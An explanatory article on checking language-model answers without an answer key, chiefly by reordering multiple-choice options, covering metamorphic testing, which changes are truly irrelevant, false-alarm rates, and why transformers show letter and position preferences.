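# Checking AI answers without an answer key: invariance to option order and other irrelevant changes

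## What an invariance check is and why it needs no answer key

An invariance check tests a question-answering system without a list of correct answers. The tester changes something in the question that does not affect the correct answer, asks again, and compares the two replies. If they differ, at least one is wrong. The change might be the name of a person in a story, the side from which somebody draws a chessboard, or the order of the options in a multiple-choice question.

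*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example. The researchers asked Phi-3-mini, a small language model, which type of energy a radiator gives off, and offered (A) heat, (B) light, (C) solar and (D) electrical. Then they moved the last option to the top, so that the list read (A) electrical, (B) heat, (C) light and (D) solar. The model answered A both times, so its first answer was heat and its second was electrical. The question has one correct option, whatever the order, so those answers cannot both be right. Someone who knew nothing about radiators could therefore tell that the model had made a mistake, though not which answer was wrong.

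Larger models change their answers less often when the options are reordered. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), small models changed 25 to 30% of their answers to law-school admission questions after the options were shuffled, while frontier models changed 0.5 to 6.2%.

### The steps of a check

1. Pick an *irrelevant change*, one that leaves the correct answer as it was. The tester has to know that the answer stays the same, which is much less than knowing what it is.
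2. Apply the change to every question and leave everything else alone.
3. Put each version to the model separately and record the reply.
4. Translate each reply into *option content* (what the chosen option says), as against the *option letter* in front of it.
5. Compare the contents.
6. Summarise over all the questions. A common summary is the *flip rate*, the share of questions whose chosen content changes under at least one of the orders tested.

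Step 4 looks like bookkeeping, but a tester who skips it gets the result backwards. Ok and colleagues put the radiator question in all four *cyclic orders*, the orders that come from rotating the list so that each option stands in each place once:

| Order | A | B | C | D | Letter chosen | Content chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | heat | light | solar | electrical | A | heat |
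| Rotated once | electrical | heat | light | solar | A | electrical |
| Rotated twice | solar | electrical | heat | light | A | solar |
| Rotated three times | light | solar | electrical | heat | A | light |

Phi-3-mini chose the same letter every time, but the option behind that letter changed with each ordering. It therefore gave four different answers to one question, so we know without an answer key that at least three of them are wrong. A model that knew the physics would answer A, B, C, D down the column, following the correct option as it moved.

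An invariance check requires extra computation. In *Maya a1*, Khan and Logesh (2026) made 3,893 calls to a model called Laya to ask it 951 questions, each with its options in several orders.

In symbols, let x be a question, T the change, and f(x) the content that the model chooses. The model is *invariant* under T if

f(Tx) = f(x)

for every x. A related property, *equivariance*, holds when the output changes in a known, matching way, as the letter in front of the correct option should when the option moves.

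How strict the equation is depends on what f represents. *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) defines f as the full set of probabilities a method assigns to the options, and calls the method order-invariant only if, for every question, those probabilities are the same in every option order. A model that gave heat a probability of 90% in one order and 60% in another would fail this definition, even though its flip rate would be zero.

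### From probabilities to an answer

A language model computes those probabilities from the text so far. It gives a score to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, then converts the scores into probabilities. Ok and colleagues end each prompt with the word "Answer:", look up the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token, rescale them to add up to one, and take the most probable letter as the answer. After the first rotation of the radiator question, the model was nearly undecided between A (electrical), at 0.56, and B (heat), at 0.44, and gave C and D almost no probability.

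A model can also write out its reasoning first, in which case the tester has to find the final letter in the text. A *decision model* writes no text. It takes a list of options and returns a probability for each in a single pass. Huang and colleagues mention that TypeSafe AI, in its documentation for the decision model Jev, advises users to reorder the options and see whether the answer stays the same, which is an invariance check offered as ordinary good practice.

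When a model writes text, its software usually draws each token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* controls how adventurous the draw is. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the scores and τ is the temperature, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

If the 0.56 and 0.44 above are for τ = 1, they become about 0.62 and 0.38 at τ = 0.5, and about 0.53 and 0.47 at τ = 2. As τ approaches zero, the probability of drawing the leading option approaches 1. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number never changes which option leads. Developers also divide scores for *calibration*, so that, for example, answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. According to Khan and Logesh, Laya divides its scores by 1.76 for choice questions with three to five options.

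Temperature matters to an invariance check because random sampling can change the answer by itself. At τ = 1, a model with these probabilities would answer electrical a little more than half the time and heat the rest of the time, even with the options in the same order. Ok and colleagues therefore always take the most probable letter instead of sampling for their main measurements. Testers who cannot do that need a *repeat control*, in which they ask the identical question again and see how often the answer changes.

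*Accuracy* is the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the *label*, the known correct answer. Unlike the flip rate, it requires labels. A model can also do well on one measure and badly on the other for the same question. Phi-3-mini answers the radiator question correctly in the published order, but it would be right in only one of the four cyclic orders. A model that chose "light" in every order would have a flip rate of zero and an accuracy of zero. Ok and colleagues call such a question *stable-wrong*.

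### The oracle problem

Software engineers had to test programs without answer keys long before anyone tested language models. They use the term *test oracle* for any means of judging whether a program's output is right, and *oracle problem* for the lack of one. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reasons for the problem, which are that the right output may be unknown, be ambiguous or take too much work to determine.

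*Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), proposed the remedy. It built on Weyuker's 1982 observation that many programs have no practical oracle, meaning a way to tell whether an output is correct. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, a tester can't easily confirm that a path is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest path from x to y is as long as the shortest path from y to x, so the tester can run the program in both directions and compare the two lengths without knowing the correct length.

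In another of their cases, the program's first answer is correct. It solves three linear equations in three unknowns, and substituting the solution back confirms that all three hold. The tester then swaps the second and third equations, which should not change the solution, but the program now reports that there is none. A variable with the wrong starting value had interfered with its choice of which row to work from. The original order happened to hide this fault, so checking the first answer against a perfect key would not have found it.

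Chen and colleagues chose the word "metamorphic" because each new test evolves from an old one. The present-day definition, as Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, state it, has the form

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

Whenever the inputs satisfy the relation Rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy the relation Rₒ. Invariance is the simplest case, in which Rᵢ holds between two inputs when the second is the first with an irrelevant change, and Rₒ is equality. Relations scale better than labels because a relation, once written down, covers every input to which it applies, while a label covers only one question. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) adds a reason why this suits language models in particular. Developers used to collect labelled examples to train a system and could set some aside for testing.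 A developer who starts from a ready-made language model has no training labels, and so usually has no test labels either.

### Invariance tests for language software

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea to a wide audience in language processing with CheckList, a method and software tool modelled partly on metamorphic testing. CheckList has three types of test. The first uses simple labelled examples. The second, the "directional expectation" test, makes a change that should push the output in a known direction. For instance, adding an insult to a complaint about an airline should not make the complaint come out more positive. The third, the invariance test, needs no labels, so Ribeiro and colleagues could run it on unlabelled tweets about airlines.

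They applied it to commercial services that classify a text as positive, negative or neutral. Swapping one place name for another, such as Cuba for Canada, changed the classification in 20.8% of cases for Google's service, 14.8% for Amazon's and 7.0% for Microsoft's. Swapping people's names changed it in 15.1%, 9.1% and 2.4% of cases, respectively. A test counted as failed only if the classification changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1, so these figures exclude very small changes.

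They also tested the effect of order on two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, which had learned to judge whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. Both models were right about 91% of the time, but putting the second question first changed 4.4% of BERT's judgements and 2.2% of RoBERTa's. All these systems are long out of date, but it is still true that a model can score well on a benchmark and fail a requirement so basic that nobody had thought to test it. The team behind Microsoft's service already tested it extensively, yet in about five hours with CheckList they found many bugs they hadn't known about.

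Cho and colleagues ran the largest trial on generative models so far, with about 560,000 tests using 36 relations on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, which are also old models by now. On average, 18% of the tests failed, but when the researchers checked 937 of the failures by hand, only around 60% were real faults. According to Terragni, a paraphrase may accidentally change the meaning, and two replies may be worded differently but both be acceptable. Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question mostly avoids both problems, because the wording stays the same and the tester can easily see whether the model chose the same option both times.

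### When the graders fall behind

A software company that lacks labels can pay people to write them. People who oversee AI have a harder problem, because the models may come to know more than anyone available to grade them. Supervising such models is called *scalable oversight*, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) describes the lack of reliable supervision as a fundamental challenge for it.

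Answer keys take more expert time to produce as questions get harder. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) notes that a single problem in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, can take human experts hours to days. Grading against a key can also go wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 152 questions from three benchmarks for which graders had marked every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as incorrect. In 148 of them, the question, the key or the grader was at fault. One grader had given no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had (√6/18)P, which is equal. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by subject experts, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the physicists corrected the grading and removed flawed questions.

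An invariance check doesn't use an answer key, so errors in a key can't affect it, and the tester doesn't need to be better than the model. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used checks of this kind on chess engines that no human can beat.

However, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that methods for drawing knowledge out of a model without labels are most useful where nobody can compare their results with the truth, so a failure may go unnoticed until it does serious damage. The same worry applies when a model passes an invariance check, because its answers can be consistent and still wrong. This can happen with people too. For *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five annotators labelled examples of a task at which language models outdo humans. Their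 labels were perfectly consistent, but about two in five were wrong. A model reached 80% accuracy on the same task without any labels.

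## Deciding which changes should not matter

If a change alters the correct answer to a question, a model that gets both versions right will fail the check. The tester therefore has to establish for each question that the change is irrelevant, because a change that is harmless in one question can alter the correct answer to another.

Write c(x) for the correct answer to question x, and Tx for the changed question. Let m be the rule that maps an answer to the changed question back into the terms of the original, for example from an option letter to the content behind it. The change is *valid* for x if

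m(c(Tx)) = c(x).

In words, the correct answer to the changed question, once mapped back, equals the correct answer to the original. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same criterion for a set of robustness tests from Meta. It counts a change as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to answer it.

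Changing the sign of the input to a program that squares numbers should never change the output, since x² = (−x)² for every x. Cho and colleagues contrast this example with language, where a rule such as "misspell a word" is a guideline that doesn't always produce a valid change. Their own misspelling routine turned a question about the capital of Chile into one about its "apitpul", which a model could reasonably answer differently. Validity also depends on the task. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review doesn't affect which film the review is about, but it may affect how positive the review is.

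### Options that refer to other options

Reordering the options can change what an option means if it refers to others by their position. Suppose a question asks which numbers are prime and offers (A) 2, (B) 3, (C) 4 and (D) both A and B. The correct answer is D. If the second and third options are swapped, B becomes 4 and C becomes 3. Option D is now false, and A and C each give only half of the old answer. A model that can identify primes has to stop choosing D, and the check will count that change as a failure.

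"None of the above" has a similar problem. If it is listed second, it literally rules out only the first option, so it is true whenever the first option is wrong, even if the correct answer is further down. If it is listed first, it has nothing above it to rule out. Most readers would probably take it to mean "none of the others", but the tester is then relying on the model to read it the same way.

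Such *relational options* are fairly common. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) drew 20 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Of these 1,140 questions, 78 (6.8%) had an "all", "none", "both" or "neither of the above" option. That option was the correct answer in 41 of them, appearing as D 37 times, C three times and B once.

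This lopsidedness can look like a position effect. One method that Hanna and Feng tested shows the model a single option at a time, with no letter and no other options, asks for a score from 0 to 100, and picks the option with the highest score. The model never sees a list, so it can't favour a position in it. Even so, GPT-4.1 mini was right on only 77.4% of the questions whose correct answer was D, against 83.5 to 86.6% for the other three letters. Excluding questions whose correct answer was a relational option raised the figure for D to 82.6%. The model could not judge "all of the above" without seeing the other options, and the questions with that kind of correct answer had it as option D.

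A reordering test can create the opposite illusion. Suppose a tester runs all four cyclic orders and compares the model's accuracy when the correct option is at A, B, C and D. For the 37 questions, the correct option makes sense only at D. If a model got all of them right at D and wrong everywhere else, its accuracy at D would be 37/1,140, or 3.2 percentage points, higher than at the other positions, which would look like a bias toward the letter D.

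Testers sometimes add relational options. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, replaced a wrong option with "none of the above" and, in some versions, then shuffled the list. A random shuffle puts the new option above the correct answer half the time. Read literally, the new option is then also true, because the correct answer is not above it. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, used the wording "None of the other answers", which means the same thing in any position.

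### Questions without exactly one right answer

A reordering check relies on every question having exactly one right option. Benchmark questions fail this condition often enough that *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), an audit of MMLU, has separate error categories for questions with several correct options, questions with none, and questions whose options are unclear or too similar.

If two options are right, a model can switch between them without making a mistake. When the two have identical wording, the tester can avoid a false alarm by comparing the text of the chosen options instead of their original positions, but this doesn't work when they are synonyms. If no option is right, a changed answer does show that the model was wrong, but it could not have answered correctly.

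The tester doesn't need to know which option is right, but does need to know that exactly one is. This requirement reduces the benefit of working without an answer key. It is easy to meet for a question about radiators, but for a graduate-level chemistry question it may take nearly as much expertise as writing the key.

Questions that ask for the *best* option are a milder case. *WiCkeD* (2025) separates them from questions with a single correct option, because the runner-up may also be a decent answer. Reordering the options is still valid, since the best one stays the best in any position, but replacing it with "none of the above" is not, because the runner-up then becomes the best answer. *WiCkeD* therefore used a classifier to identify these questions, which caught over 98.9% of them, and left them unchanged. By contrast, the labelling guide in *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025)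 allows the replacement for a question like 2 + 2, where no other number is correct once 4 is removed.

### Irrelevant by logic, by convention, or usually

When every option makes sense on its own and exactly one is right, reordering the options doesn't change which one is correct. It may still break a convention. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) note in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* that test-design guides recommend listing options in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3, because a random order may make a question needlessly hard for weaker students. They found that more than 95% of MMLU follows a logical order, which shuffling destroys. A model that changes its answer after such a shuffle has made a real mistake, because the correct number hasn't changed. But the tester can't conclude that the model prefers certain letters, since the loss of logical order may have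 caused the mistake.

Moving "all of the above" to the top of a list of answer options is harmless only if the reader follows the convention that the phrase means "all of the others".

Many other changes are irrelevant usually, and the tester has to look out for the exceptions:

- A new name can carry evidence. In most arithmetic problems it makes no difference whether Anna or Peter buys the apples, but it does if the question is which of a child's two parents gave birth.
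- Rounding after a unit conversion can alter the nearest option. A ribbon of 1.8 inches is about 4.6 cm long, so it is closer to 4 cm than to 5.5 cm. If the tester rewrites its length as 5 cm, the nearest option becomes 5.5 cm.
- Turning a picture upside down leaves a cat a cat, but it makes a 6 into a 9.

*Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) compares two ways to automate this decision. A human annotator rated 96 altered questions from 0, for a change that should have no effect on the answer, to 3, for one that clearly shifts support to another option. A standard measure of the distance in meaning between the original and altered texts did not predict these ratings, with a correlation of −0.10. Ratings from a language model that saw the question, the original reasoning and the rating guide had a correlation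 of 0.89 with the annotator's. Distance in meaning is a poor guide because the effect of a change depends on the question, and even a tiny change can be decisive. For example, calling bacon a vegetable is a big change, but it matters only if the answer depends on whether bacon is meat.

### How a few invalid changes swamp the real failures

Suppose the change is invalid for 40 of 1,000 questions, and the model gives a different answer on 36 of those 40, as a careful reader should. These 36 are false alarms, and their number doesn't depend on how reliable the model is on the other 960 questions.

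| Real failure rate on the valid questions | Real failures | False alarms | False alarms as a share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 240 | 36 | 13% |
| 5% | 48 | 36 | 43% |
| 1% | about 10 | 36 | 79% |
| 0.5% | about 5 | 36 | 88% |

For a weak model, the invalid questions are a nuisance. For a strong one, they are most of the result. In general, if v is the share of invalid changes, a is the share of those that cause an alarm, and r is the real failure rate on the rest, then the false share of alarms is

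va / (va + (1 − v)r).

As models improve, r falls, while a probably rises because better models are more likely to detect that the question has changed. With r at 1% and a at 90%, false alarms outnumber real failures once v exceeds 1.1%. A question set that was accurate enough for testing 2023 models may therefore contain too many errors for testing current ones.

Repeating a test doesn't reliably filter out false alarms caused by invalid input changes. Cho and colleagues found that such changes were the most common cause of false alarms in their trial. When they reran the failed tests, 46% of the false alarms with this cause recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. A likely reason is that the damaged question stays the same in every run, while many real faults depend partly on chance.

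### Screening the changes

A tester who wants to reorder options could screen the questions like this:

1. Write down the validity condition for the change, including how to map the answers back.
2. Search the options for phrases such as "all of the above" and "both", and for references to other letters. Then reword those options so that they make sense in any place, keep the original order, or drop the question.
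3. Look for duplicate options, synonyms, and questions with several right answers or none. Somebody who knows the subject has to do part of this.
4. If the change removes or replaces options, set aside questions that ask for the "best" or "most likely" answer.
5. Have people read a random sample of original and changed questions side by side, without seeing the model's answers. If they find no invalid change in n pairs, the true share is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence), so ruling out a share of 1% takes about 300 clean pairs.
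6. Read the alarms as well. A strong model produces few of them, so this is cheap, and the tester can report how many were real.

The text search in step 2 is the easiest part to automate. Canaverde, Pires and colleagues (2025) found 18 questions with relational options in *LegalBench.PT*, a benchmark of Portuguese law, before they shuffled the rest. If an option named another letter, they kept the original order. If the last option was "all of the above" or "none of the above", they shuffled only the options before it. This keeps the question valid, but that option always comes last, so the question can't be used to compare positions fairly. *An Automatic Question Usability Evaluation Toolkit* (2024) uses string matching to flag both phrases, along with options that are out of sequence.

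Benchmark builders can also exclude awkward questions from the start. The screening instructions for *SuperGPQA* (2025), a benchmark of graduate-level questions, rule out "all of the above" and "none of the above", negated questions, and questions that ask for the "best" or "worst" option. The stated reason for avoiding negated and "most likely" questions is that their supposedly wrong options are prone to meeting the question's conditions too.

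Published reordering tests have not always screened their questions. Sánchez Salido and colleagues removed MMLU questions that might not suit their replacement option, leaving 13,346, about 95% of the benchmark. Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Cavalin and colleagues describe a comparable filter for the MMLU questions they shuffled, so some of the inconsistency they measured may come from the questions.

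Romanou and colleagues did the most thorough validation. They focused on the four changes most likely to do damage (typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words) and applied them to six benchmarks. A language model judged 2,400 altered questions and found only five in which the change had affected crucial information, for example by breaking up "greater than". At that rate, about 0.2%, false alarms would be a small minority of the failures detected, even for a model with a real failure rate of 1%.

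However, three experts also judged a smaller sample, and they agreed with one another in only 89% of cases. So in about one case in ten, at least one expert thought the change was invalid. The true share of invalid changes may be well above 0.2%, and the table shows how much that would matter.

Hand checks can also show which changes to avoid. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) examined a sample of 381 of its 38,692 altered programming tasks. Most of the changes kept the tasks' meaning, but the more aggressive ones, from a toolkit designed to fool models, risked altering it.

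*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) used a statistical test instead. The researchers added context to statistics questions from MMLU and had 26 models answer each version 30 times. If the additions had given away answers or misled the models, the number of correct answers should have shifted, but the differences centred on zero for every model. This test needs an answer key, and it can miss invalid changes if some make questions easier and others make them harder, because the effects cancel out. The researchers note that it doesn't prove each individual change is neutral, which an invariance check requires before it can count a changed answer as an error.

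## Why the order of options changes a language model's answer

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, or *vector*, and updates these vectors layer by layer. In every layer, an operation called *attention* mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector. Order affects attention in two ways:

- A *causal mask* lets each token take in information only from itself and earlier tokens, because the model's task is to predict the next token from the previous ones.
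- A *position encoding* makes the amount of attention between two tokens depend on where they stand in the text.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that every other operation in a transformer treats a token's vector the same way, wherever the token appears.

In the radiator question, order enters as follows:

1. When heat is option A, the model computes the vector for "heat" from the question alone, since the other options come later.
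2. When heat is option D, the vector for "heat" also takes in light, solar and electrical.
3. The position encoding changes too, because "heat" is now closer to the word "Answer:" at the end of the prompt.
4. At "Answer:", the model draws on all these vectors to score the four letters. The vectors differ between the two orders, so the scores generally do too.

Wang and colleagues found that the most common type of position encoding tends to favour nearby text, while the causal mask tends to favour distant text. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) gives a mathematical account of the mask's effect, in which the influence of early tokens builds up from layer to layer. The combined effect of the mask and the encoding doesn't rise or fall steadily with distance, so models don't always favour the first option or always favour the last. For example, *One Bias After Another*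 (2026) tested reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models. One of them strongly favoured the last option and the others favoured the first. Removing the internal signals that represent position reduced the bias in many cases, but didn't eliminate it.

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested the causal mask by moving a different part of the prompt. They gave 21 models a passage, a question about it and four options. The models averaged 69.3% accuracy when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came last, which was about as bad as having no passage at all. When the passage comes last, the mask keeps it out of the options' vectors, so the model can only compare the two at the very end. Several further results point to the mask:

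- BERT and similar models, which have no causal mask, were equally accurate with either arrangement.
- When the researchers put the passage first but blocked the options' attention to it, accuracy fell to 42.5%.
- When they put the passage last but copied in the option vectors from the better arrangement, accuracy rose by 6.0 points.

The models' unfamiliarity with seeing the passage last explains little of the gap, since giving them five examples in that format raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The experiment shows that the mask can change answers, but it doesn't measure how much of the effect of *option* order comes from the mask.

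Order can matter even without a causal mask. The decision model Laya reads text in both directions but uses a position encoding, and Khan and Logesh found that reordering the options changed its answer to 25.8% of questions. They then trained two versions of Laya on the same data. The version that read the options in sequence, as usual, had a flip rate of 7.2%. The flip rate was 0.5% in the other version, where every option started at the same encoded position and the options could not attend to one another.

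### A preference and a close contest

A change in the options' scores doesn't always change the answer. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, suggested that an answer flips when the model is uncertain between its top two or three options and also favors certain positions.

Suppose a model gives "heat" a score of 2.0 and "electrical" 1.7 based on content alone, and adds 0.5 to whichever option is listed as A. The other two options score too low to matter.

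| Content scores | Option at A | Score for heat | Score for electrical | Probability of heat | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.7 | heat | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.69 | heat |
| 2.0 and 1.7 | electrical | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.45 | electrical |
| 2.0 and 1.0 | heat | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.82 | heat |
| 2.0 and 1.0 | electrical | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.62 | heat |

The bonus for A flips the answer when the content scores differ by 0.3. When they differ by 1.0, the answer stays the same, but the probability of heat still drops from 0.82 to 0.62.

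More generally, let s₁ and s₂ be the content scores of the leading option and its rival, and let bᵢ be the bonus for letter i. If the leading option stands at letter i and the rival at letter j, the leading option wins when

s₁ − s₂ > bⱼ − bᵢ.

The answer therefore flips if some order gives the rival option an advantage larger than the gap. If the model has no preference between letters, even a tiny gap keeps the answer the same in every order, as long as the tester takes the most probable letter instead of sampling.

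Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had only indirect evidence of uncertainty, because they couldn't see the probabilities of the models they tested, GPT-4 and InstructGPT. They asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, and the models answered yes for over 94% of the questions whose answers had flipped. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the models would answer yes for questions whose answers hadn't flipped. In some cases, the leading options were also close because of how the question was written. For a question about what most items in shops are "even when they are on sale", the two leading options were "overpriced" and "expensive".

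For 41 models on 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues measured the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable letters, with each question's options in their published order. They then tested how well this gap separates questions whose answers flip when the options are reordered from questions whose answers are stable. They used AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen flipping question has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen stable one, so 0.5 would be no better than random guessing. The median AUC was 0.85.

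This result could be misleading for two reasons, and the researchers checked both on questions with at least three options, where the AUC was 0.87. First, the model's answer in the published order affects both the size of the gap and whether the question counts as flipping. Leaving that answer out of the flip count lowered the AUC only to 0.82. Second, a small gap might just mean that the question is hard. But among questions that a model got wrong in every order, the gap still separated those where the wrong answer changed from those where it stayed the same, with an AUC of 0.76.

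Laya shows the same pattern. Khan and Logesh sorted its questions by the model's average confidence across orders and found flip rates of 54% in the least confident third, 16% in the middle third and 8% in the most confident third. These findings are all correlational, because nobody in these studies changed how uncertain a model was about a question and then checked whether its answer started or stopped flipping.

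The two-part account suggests two ways step-by-step reasoning could help. The model reasons after reading all the options, so it can consider them all, which may weaken its preference for certain positions. Reasoning may also widen the gap between the options, making position less likely to decide the answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the correct option at each letter in turn. Asking the small model Qwen3-1.7B to think step by step cut the difference between its best and worst letters from 15.3 to 5.1 points, but that result doesn't show which explanation is right.

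### How PriDe separates letters from content

A model's *letter prior* is its preference for an option letter or position, regardless of what the option says. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave llama-30B, an early model, 1,000 MMLU questions with correct answers spread evenly across the letters. It chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. These percentages reflect both the letter prior and what the model knows, so the researchers devised a method, PriDe, to separate the two.

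PriDe assumes that the probability of each letter is a product:

P(letter i, given the order) = prior(i) × belief(option at i) / Z.

Here "belief" is the probability the model would give an option on content alone, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. PriDe also assumes that neither the prior nor the beliefs depend on the order. In logarithms,

log P(letter i, given the order) = log prior(i) + log belief(option at i) − log Z.

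Now average this over all K cyclic orders. Every option stands at letter i exactly once, so the average of the belief term is the same for A as for B, C or D. Z varies with the order but not with the letter, so its average is also the same for every letter. What remains is

average of log P(letter i) = log prior(i) + constant.

To get the prior, PriDe averages each letter's log-probabilities, exponentiates the averages, and rescales the results to add up to one. This requires no labels.

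The heat and electrical example, reduced to two options, shows that PriDe works when the assumptions hold. With heat at A, the probabilities of A and B are 0.69 and 0.31. With electrical at A, they are 0.55 and 0.45. PriDe's averages give a prior of 0.62 for A and 0.38 for B. Their ratio is about 1.65, or exp(0.5), which matches the bonus we put in. Dividing the probabilities in each order by the prior and rescaling them gives heat 0.57 both times, so the answer no longer changes with the order.

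Reordering the options for every question would take a lot of compute, so PriDe reorders them for only a small share of questions, such as 5%. It averages the priors from those questions and divides that average out of the model's predictions for the rest. Zheng and colleagues found that the estimate was stable whether they used 2% or 20% of the questions, and that a prior from one subject area worked reasonably well in another.

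Ok and colleagues used PriDe's prior to test the other half of the two-part account. They estimated the prior from 5% of the questions and examined the flipping questions among the rest. If a letter preference decides between closely matched options, the answers to these questions should fall more often on letters with higher prior values. They measured the match with a cosine, which is 1 when two patterns point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The median was 0.87 on four-option benchmarks, compared with −0.10 when they assigned the prior's values to the wrong letters.

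They also divided the estimated prior out of the scores, and the answers that flipped were then spread about a third less unevenly over the letters. Dividing out the scrambled prior instead made the spread about a third more uneven. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it changes only the model's output and doesn't show how the preference arises inside the model.

However, dividing out the prior left the number of questions whose answers flipped almost unchanged. If one fixed prior caused all the flips, the correction should have removed them, as it did in our example. The preference may differ from question to question, or PriDe's assumptions may be wrong, and Ok and colleagues don't separate these possibilities. There is good reason to doubt the assumption that beliefs don't depend on the order, because with a causal mask, an option's vector depends on which options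 come before it.

The source of the prior is also unclear. Zheng and colleagues found that models of different sizes from the same family did not consistently prefer the same letter, even though they had the same training data. This is evidence against the explanation that a model prefers C, for example, because C was the correct answer unusually often in that data. The researchers suspect a complicated interaction between the data, its order, the model's size and other training choices.

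### The letter or the place?

In an ordinary prompt, A is always first, so PriDe's prior covers both a preference for the letter A and a preference for the first position. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues labeled the options with the letters in random order, such as B, D, A, C. They then measured how much GPT-3.5's accuracy on MMLU varied with the letter of the correct option. The standard deviation was 5.1 points, slightly below the 5.5 with the usual order, so the model's preference seemed to follow the letter. When they removed the letters, the variation between positions was only 1.0 point.

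They concluded that the letters were the main cause and that position had a smaller, irregular effect. Some models, including llama-30B, still clearly preferred certain positions without the letters. But removing the letters also changed how the models answered. GPT-3.5 had to write out its chosen option in full, and this change might have caused the improvement.

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, varied the two separately. Their test, NonsenseQA, has 1,000 questions, each with four options. The questions and options are random words, and one option, chosen at random, counts as correct. Knowledge can't help, so a model should score about 25%. The researchers labeled the options with either letters or identical dashes, and asked for either a letter or the full text of an option. Each prompt began with five worked examples, and in the main runs the correct option was in the same position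 in the examples and the test question.

| In front of the options | Form of the answer | Results for 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| letters | a letter | all averaged at least 40%, some above 95% |
| dashes | a letter | lower overall, but several still scored high |
| letters | full text | six averaged close to 25% |
| dashes | full text | eight averaged about 25% |

The form of the answer made more difference than the labels, which supports the doubt about the earlier experiment.

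But a built-in preference for one letter can't explain the high scores. A model that always chose A would be right only when the correct answers were at A, so it would average 25% across the four positions. The models scored higher because they picked up the pattern in the worked examples. GPT-OSS referred to the example answers in its written reasoning. When the correct answers were in random positions, all the models scored around 25%.

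Following a pattern is a sensible way to guess at a meaningless question, but it sometimes affects answers to real questions too, which is a problem. When Li and colleagues added five worked examples to MMLU questions and asked for direct answers, the accuracy gap between the best and worst letters for the correct option grew from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 1.6 to 10.1 for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. For GPT-5.2 it shrank slightly, from 3.6 to 2.2. A letter preference can therefore come from the prompt as well as from the model.

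Khan and Logesh separated the effects of letter and place most cleanly, by giving Laya lists of options with identical descriptions and randomly assigned letters. Any preference therefore had to be for a letter or a place, and Laya showed both. With twelve options, the most preferred place received 18% of the probability and the least preferred 4%, compared with 8.3% under an even split. The letter preference was a little over half as large. In the version whose options all shared the same encoded position, the place preference almost disappeared, but a letter preference remained.

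Option letters can even counteract a model's preference for a position. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) had models write multiple-choice questions, and the models put the correct option first more often without letters than with them. Writing questions is a different task from answering them, but this is another sign that removing the letters doesn't remove the effect of position.

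### Did the models memorise the published order?

A competing explanation is *contamination*, meaning that the models' training data included the benchmark questions. A model might then have memorized that the answer to a question was C, and keep answering C after the options are reordered.

In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that many models beat random guessing even when they saw only the options and not the question. This ability was strongly correlated with contamination, while the position of the options had a relatively minor effect. But answering without the question is a different problem from changing an answer when the options are reordered, and the two may have different causes.

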